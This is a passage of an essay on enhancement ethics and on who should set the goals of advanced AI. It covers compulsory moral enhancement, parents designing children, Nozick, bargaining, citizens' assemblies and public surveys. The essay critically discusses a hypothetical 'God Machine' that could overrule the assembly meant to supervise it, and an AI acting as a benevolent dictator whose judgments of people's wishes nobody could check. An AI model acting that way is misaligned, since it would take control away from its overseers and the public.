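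But the right Sandberg defends is negative, so nobody has to help anyone exercise it. The second lawyer's rival hasn't touched her body and therefore hasn't violated that right. Sandberg sees little risk that everyone will adopt the same enhancements, because a tolerant society values its dissenters and some people will refuse in order to stand out. That seems plausible for tattoos, but less so for a drug that determines who gets promoted.

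### Compulsory moral enhancement

One proposal would take away the right to refuse. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that science increasingly lets small groups, or even one person, kill millions, and that in a population of billions a few will want to. They proposed research into drugs or genetic treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they wrote that if such treatments became safe, they should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are least likely to want them.

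This is a better case for compulsion than any argument about the patient's own good, because someone who refuses to become less murderous endangers other people, who cannot decline the risk, just as they cannot decline the risk of a superintelligence launch. Refusing the infusion mostly endangers the patient herself. Persson and Savulescu admitted that such treatments were hardly possible yet. Their later work has moved away from compulsion, according to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*.

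In reply, Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that people who cannot do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made people able to stand "though free to fall". Harris also doubted that a drug could remove only the bad emotions. He thought a person who felt no strong aversion to someone who had tortured her family would have lost something necessary for morality. He preferred education and better reasoning.

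The objection about freedom doesn't apply to a drug that merely strengthens sympathy. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, point out that women are on average more sympathetic than men, and that nobody thinks women are less free. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* adds that people who are capable of acting well can still need help to resist temptation.

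Harris's objection applies better to Persson and Savulescu's thought experiment, the "God Machine". This computer monitors every mind and changes a person's decision just before he commits murder, torture or rape, without his noticing. It doesn't prevent lesser wrongs, such as cheating on taxes. Persson and Savulescu argue that most people would still choose freely, just as a man who decides to stay in a room stays freely even if, unknown to him, the door is locked. They also argue that nobody has a right to commit atrocities, so the would-be murderer loses little compared with what his victim would have lost. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) questions whether anything that rules out choosing to be good can count as moral enhancement.

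Harris may be right about virtue, but a child whom the machine saved from torture would hardly care whether her attacker had earned moral credit. A more serious worry is who controls the machine. Persson and Savulescu would let an elected assembly review the machine's rules but have the machine block attempts to legalize certain acts, so it could overrule the people meant to supervise it.

A compulsory drug might also fail in practice. If one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. A drug that worked on 99% of them would leave 80, and one person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

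### Choosing for children

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. Children cannot refuse a change that their parents make before birth.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that designing a child's genes could damage her freedom even if the changes were good for her. A daughter whose parents push her towards music can argue with them or take up football instead, but she cannot argue with a genetic design they chose before she existed. Habermas thought she might then be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thought that she and her parents would not be equals, because they had designed her and she could never design them. He accepted genetic treatment for serious disease, since parents can reasonably presume that the child would consent.

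Liberals reply that nobody chooses their own genes, whether their parents select them or leave them to chance, and that a talent for music doesn't force anyone to play. Ordinary upbringing can also be irreversible, since an adult cannot undo violin lessons that began at age four. Habermas could answer that selected genes reflect the parents' plans for the child, unlike genes left to chance. But then the harm depends largely on how strongly parents insist on their plans, which is already a problem with many parents.

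Agar proposed in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) that parents may enhance a child only in ways that don't narrow her choice of life. Under this rule, parents could improve a child's health but might not be allowed to give her a body built for one sport. The rule resembles the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future.

But Agar's rule doesn't remove the pressure to keep up with others. American regulators approved growth hormone for very short but healthy children in 2003, and Joyce Lee and colleagues (2006) estimated that each extra inch cost about $52,000. Being taller would probably help a child in many different lives, but if every child grew an extra inch, the same children would still be the shortest. Parents would be making the same choice as the lawyers, but for a child, who would have to take the injections.

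The American philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents designing their children, even if it doesn't threaten the children's autonomy. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents should accept children as gifts rather than products of their will, and that a drive for mastery undermines this acceptance. He also argues that people share the burden of bad luck partly because they don't think anyone is to blame for it. If parents could have prevented a disability, others may be less willing to help. He says that parents of children with Down syndrome already feel blamed.

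Frances Kamm replied in 2005 that wanting control is not a fault when the aim is good, and that parents can love the child they have while trying to improve her life. That answers Sandel's charge of arrogance fairly well, but his point about blame is harder to dismiss. Parents who are blamed for declining embryo screening might keep the legal right to refuse but lose the sympathy and money that now make refusal practical.

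### Would enhanced and unenhanced people be equals?

Fukuyama fears that people who refused enhancement would lose equality as well as sympathy. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he called the shared nature behind equal rights "Factor X", meaning what remains when one ignores people's looks, class and talents. He thought it consisted of many human traits working together, so changing some of them in some people could undermine everyone's equality. In the same year, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warned that enhanced people might enslave or kill unenhanced people, or that unenhanced people might attack first. They proposed a treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes.

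Buchanan answers that moral status depends on passing a threshold. Anyone who can respond to moral reasons and be held accountable is a person, and all persons have the same basic status. A Nobel laureate reasons better than most people but has no stronger right to life, and making her ten times cleverer would not give her one.

Agar is less confident. He argues that people give persons a higher status than mice, and that it would be a strange coincidence if no status were higher than that of humans. Beings with a higher status might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for some great benefit. People cannot say what capacity would give a being that status, but this is weak evidence against such a capacity, because mice cannot understand personhood either. Still, it leaves little reason to believe that the capacity exists, and people who claimed to have it would have an obvious interest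 in being believed.

Even if Buchanan is right about moral status, enhancement could reduce political equality. Adults exclude children from voting and run institutions that some cognitively disabled people cannot understand. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers whether greatly enhanced people might claim a similar right to set up institutions too complex for anyone else to take part in. Ordinary people would then still be persons, but others would make their decisions for them.

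*The Case for Enhancing People*, an essay in The New Atlantis, maintains that existing institutions are enough for enhanced and unenhanced people to live together in peace. Those institutions do protect weak people from strong ones, but they developed among people whose abilities did not differ very much. Slaveholders had plenty of evidence that the people they enslaved were persons, and it did not stop them. Unenhanced people would be safer keeping votes, property and allies among the enhanced than relying on a philosophical argument.

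### Ways to make refusal possible

The Amish show that a community can refuse much of modern technology and thrive. There are about 400,000 of them in North America, roughly twice as many as twenty years ago, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. They avoid the lawyers' trap because each local congregation decides together whether to allow a device, so a farmer without a tractor competes mainly with neighbors who don't have one either.

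Communities that refuse technology, such as the Amish, still depend on outsiders for hospitals, customers and defense, and the larger society has to make exceptions for them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, though Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children. Refusal can also harm a community's own members. In 2014 a measles outbreak in Ohio infected 383 people, nearly all of them Amish and most of them unvaccinated. Communities that refused AI-designed vaccines could have similar outbreaks. Those that refused life extension, like Davis's Will-nots, would not endanger others in this way.

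Most people who refuse a technology don't live among others who refuse it, so they need ordinary services that work without it. In 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to a life offline. In 2024, Norway strengthened the right to pay cash in shops.

Such guarantees cost more per user as fewer people use them. If keeping bank counters open costs $50 million a year, the annual cost per customer is $50 with a million customers and $5,000 with 10,000. The remaining users would have to persuade everyone else to keep paying.

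Employment law could also help people who refuse. Since 2006, Wisconsin has forbidden anyone to require another person to have a microchip implanted. But an employer who can't require an implant can still promote the fastest workers, even if implants made them faster. Lawmakers could order employers to ignore that advantage in some jobs, though few patients would want a hospital to ignore it when hiring surgeons.

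People also need to be able to change their minds. A right to leave a community that rejects enhancement protects its members from their elders, as long as they have money and somewhere to go. It would protect them much less if Sparrow is right that some implants work only if they are put in while the brain is young. A man raised without one might leave at twenty and never catch up. People who accept an enhancement also need to be able to stop using it, and a drug is easier to give up than an implant that requires surgery to remove.

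## Who should decide which of these goals are pursued?

People who can refuse an enhancement still have no say in whether a company develops it. A few companies now make most of those decisions, although Amodei, who runs one of them, thinks it is "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". He also thinks market forces drive many of AI's benefits, which would mean no company really chooses them. But markets give the most influence to people with the most money. If 1,000 rich people would each pay $1 million for the infusion and 100 million poor people would each pay $5 for a malaria vaccine, the infusion would bring in twice as much.

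### Who decides in late 2026

Founders have a great deal of power. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't overrule him. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. Investors seldom decide whether a company works on ending aging or on selling advertisements, but they can refuse to fund research that would earn nothing for years.

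The US government has mostly let the companies decide. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies don't have to use a common auditor or testing method.

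None of these promises covers what the technology is used for, so a company could keep them all and still spend its whole budget on life extension for billionaires.

In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to consult companies, consumers and religious organizations and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The consultations could give a say to people who have had none so far, though the group's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. On December 3, officials and the six companies agreed that the companies would have their internal teams and auditors by the end of the year and minimum standards by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

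### Do the goals serve a narrow group?

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the companies inherited their goals from a linked set of ideologies. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to superhuman minds or to people becoming something more than human. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community, which tries to improve reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

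Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the eugenics movement that Julian Huxley belonged to. Later transhumanists gave up state coercion, but Gebru and Torres think the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive among people who build artificial general intelligence. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so researchers should build AI for defined tasks. An AI that only designs lung drugs would meet that standard.

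Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label lumps together people who strongly disagree. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions outsiders would find strange, such as that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as one creed, although many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Globaïa includes the same caveat in its summary of the paper, and adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

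Other replies go further. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing futurism, put "Conspiracy Theories" in the title of their article on the subject. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025) discusses that article. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own rhetoric to twentieth-century arguments about Christian beliefs in a coming paradise on Earth.

The charge of conspiracy theory seems unfair, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit most of the labels. But an idea's origins can't settle whether it is good, whichever side cites them. Eugenicists also founded some of the first birth-control clinics, and few people refuse contraception for that reason. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument when they ask who had a say in the goals, because that complaint doesn't depend on whether any founder knew of Huxley.

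In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), the British scholar Alexander Thomas makes an argument that depends less on ancestry. He separates libertarian transhumanists, who emphasize the individual's right to upgrade, from "techno-progressives" such as Hughes, who want the benefits to reach everyone. He thinks transhumanists in general pay too little attention to the economy in which companies develop the technology. They say they value inclusion, plurality and constant questioning, but he argues that advanced capitalism treats people as instruments and crowds those values out. He calls one result "transcendent conformity". The two lawyers who both take a drug they would rather not need are an example.

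Thomas's argument explains why leaders' good intentions may change little. It is weaker as a prediction, because capitalism has produced different results in different conditions. HIV drugs, for example, were once far too expensive for poor countries but later became cheap.

The critics can also narrow the choice. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from Yudkowsky's institute, a manifesto by Andreessen and a statement by Gebru's institute. It concludes that people who fear extinction tend to leave the decisions to experts, that people who want to speed up AI reject regulation, and that some critics think AI's harms are too deeply rooted for reform to fix. One text per group is a small sample, and Gebru's institute does propose an alternative, in which communities help design technology and may refuse it.

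### What people would want if they knew more

One possibility is to let AI decide. Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI systems might one day hand out resources based on what they think is worth rewarding in people. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) links this idea to the image of an AI as a benevolent dictator.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a way to tie such a system to people's wishes. The AI would start with what each person wants now and work out what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more the person they wish they were. It would then compare these extrapolated wishes across humanity and act only where they largely agreed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need wider agreement to act than to hold back.

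The proposal is meant to avoid making today's mistakes permanent. If the citizens of ancient Athens had built a machine to carry out their actual wishes, it would have kept slavery going.

Its main weakness is that nobody could check the result. If a woman refuses the infusion and the AI tells her that she would want it after fifty more years of thought, she can't prove it wrong. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers can bully people in the name of their "real" selves, and an AI's claim to know those selves would be more convincing than any ruler's has been. The answer might also depend on details of the method, such as whether the imagined woman reads Kass before or after Fischer. And people's wishes might not converge.

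### Waiting before irreversible choices

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a slower method in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend as long as it needs discussing what future it wants, and only after that take steps it can't undo. Ordinary life would continue during this "long reflection". The philosopher William MacAskill defended a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

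Somebody has to stop the people who won't wait. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would take something like a world government with the power to prevent change. MacAskill himself described a "lock-in paradox", in which a society may have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open to change.

His later work relies less on waiting. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade, and that some decisions can't be put off until better advice is available. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they doubted that people would agree on the best future even after reflecting, and put more hope in trade between groups with different values.

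In early 2026 MacAskill used the name "viatopia" for the kind of society he thinks people should aim for next. Such a society is well placed to find a good long-term future but has not yet chosen one. The risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, most options are still open, and people make big decisions carefully. Viatopia would be much less demanding than a pause of centuries, but the idea is also vaguer. For example, people who disagree about aging would probably also disagree about whether a cure for it keeps options open or closes them.

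### Many communities and a right to leave

Nozick doubted that any one society could be best for everybody. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he described a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and live by their own rules. One community might share all its property and another might ban the infusion. A central authority would do little more than stop communities from attacking each other or keeping members who want to leave. Communities that people disliked would lose members, and others could copy the ones that worked.

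Nozick's framework can work without anyone finding out what the best life is, which is a great advantage. But it deals poorly with anything that crosses a border. If one community builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, living in another community is no protection. Moving also takes money and a community that will let the newcomer in, and the framework doesn't guarantee either.

### Dividing resources among value systems

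People with different values could also make a deal. Suppose some people want Earth's wilderness left alone and others want to build as much as possible. A vote would give one side everything, but a deal in which the builders use other planets could give both sides most of what they want.

The American mathematician John Nash worked out in 1950 how to choose between possible deals. The parties first establish how well each of them would do without a deal. They then pick the deal with the largest product of gains,

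(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is what a side gets from the deal and d is what it would get without one. A side can't win by claiming to care ten times as much, because multiplying all its numbers by ten leaves the ranking of the deals unchanged.

The formula's weakness is that it depends on d, what each side would get without a deal. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 units of resources. If each would get nothing without a deal, they split the units 50–50. If one could seize 60 without a deal and the other only 20, the formula gives the first group 70 and the second 30. Bargaining therefore preserves existing power and rewards anyone who can make a credible threat. People who have nothing to bargain with, including those not yet born, depend on somebody else to speak for them.

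### Asking the public

A citizens' assembly gives a say to people without money or power. Organizers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population in age, sex, region and other traits. The members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended much freer access to abortion in 2017, and the following year 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

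That process ended in a binding vote, but most don't. Governments can ignore an assembly, and its organizers can influence the result by choosing the question and the experts. A 2021 global assembly on climate change had only about 100 members, and no government had to follow its advice.

Discussion is also more useful for some disagreements than for others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs mostly differed over forecasts and what causes what. Values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about AI and human relationships. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that an AI companion had reduced people's measured loneliness, but he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was what mattered.

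The pattern comes from guests on one podcast, so it may not hold for the public. If it does, evidence could help an assembly narrow a dispute about how soon the infusion would reach Nigeria, but it would help much less with a dispute about whether a life needs an end.

### Should aging be optional everywhere?

Suppose a safe infusion exists and the world has to decide whether to let everyone choose it. A woman of 80 wants it, but most people in her country want it banned. The five methods would treat her very differently.

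| Method | Answer for the world | What happens to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Yes, if better-informed people would largely agree | She may get it over her neighbors' objections |
| Long reflection | Not yet, if the change would be hard to undo | She probably dies waiting |
| Nozick's framework | Each community decides for itself | She gets it if she can move and another community admits her |
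| Bargaining | Yes, if supporters compensate opponents | She gets it, but may pay a tax or give up some rights |
| Citizens' assemblies | Whatever members recommend and governments accept | She loses if her country follows a vote against it |

The result of using extrapolated volition depends on why people object to the infusion. If they mainly imagine extra decades of frailty, as the American survey by Donner and colleagues suggests, they would probably change their minds once they knew that the infusion keeps people healthy. If they share Kass's belief that mortality makes people take life seriously, more facts might not persuade them. The AI would then find no agreement and do nothing.

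During 50 years of reflection, about 3.1 billion people would die at today's death rate, though the infusion would not have prevented all of those deaths. An advocate of reflection could answer that one woman can stop taking the infusion, but an electorate of people who never grow old or give up their power would be much harder to reverse. In MacAskill's viatopia, countries might therefore allow the infusion quite soon, provided they first limited terms of office and taxed very old fortunes.

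The bargaining answer depends on what supporters could do without a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having no treatment is worth 0 to both sides.

| Deal | Supporters | Opponents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sale | 10 | −3 | Opponents refuse |
| Sale with a moderate tax that pays for things opponents value | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Sale with a heavy tax | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The moderate tax wins. But if supporters could sell the infusion without anyone's permission, they would already have 10, and no deal in the table would offer them more. Opponents therefore have to bargain before a company can act alone.

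An assembly's decision is the hardest to predict. Most of Pew's respondents in 2013 didn't want the treatment for themselves, but members of an assembly might well allow others to have a treatment they would refuse themselves.

Nozick's framework seems the best of the five for the infusion itself, as long as other rules deal with crowding and power, because most of the effects of one woman's choice fall on her. It is the worst for deciding whether to launch a superintelligence that might discover the infusion. Nobody can move away from that risk, so the decision has to be collective.

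### What people say they want from AI

Surveys give a rough idea of what a collective decision might look like. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. So an agreement between the White House and six American companies is unlikely to satisfy most of the world, even if the companies keep it.

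In another 2025 survey, Pew asked 5,023 American adults how large a role AI should play in various tasks. About two-thirds accepted at least a small role in developing new medicines, but 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. These Americans seem open to the medical goals but much less willing to let AI guide their lives.

In the largest exercise, in December 2025, Anthropic had an AI interview about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. One question was what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The most common kind of answer, at about 19%, was that they wanted to do their jobs better. Others wanted to grow as people, organize their lives or have more free time. Only about 9% mainly wanted changes to society, such as cures for disease or an end to poverty.

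The participants were users of the company's product who had volunteered to talk to it, so they don't represent the public, especially people without internet access. They were also asked what AI could do for them personally, which invites modest answers. Someone who asks for help with her email may still welcome a cure for Alzheimer's. Even so, most of these people did not think of the executives' goals first.

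In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from several countries judge chatbot answers, and compared their judgments with its own rules for how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules and declined to change others. The participants had a say in how a chatbot talks, but OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decision, and it did not ask them which of the large goals to pursue.
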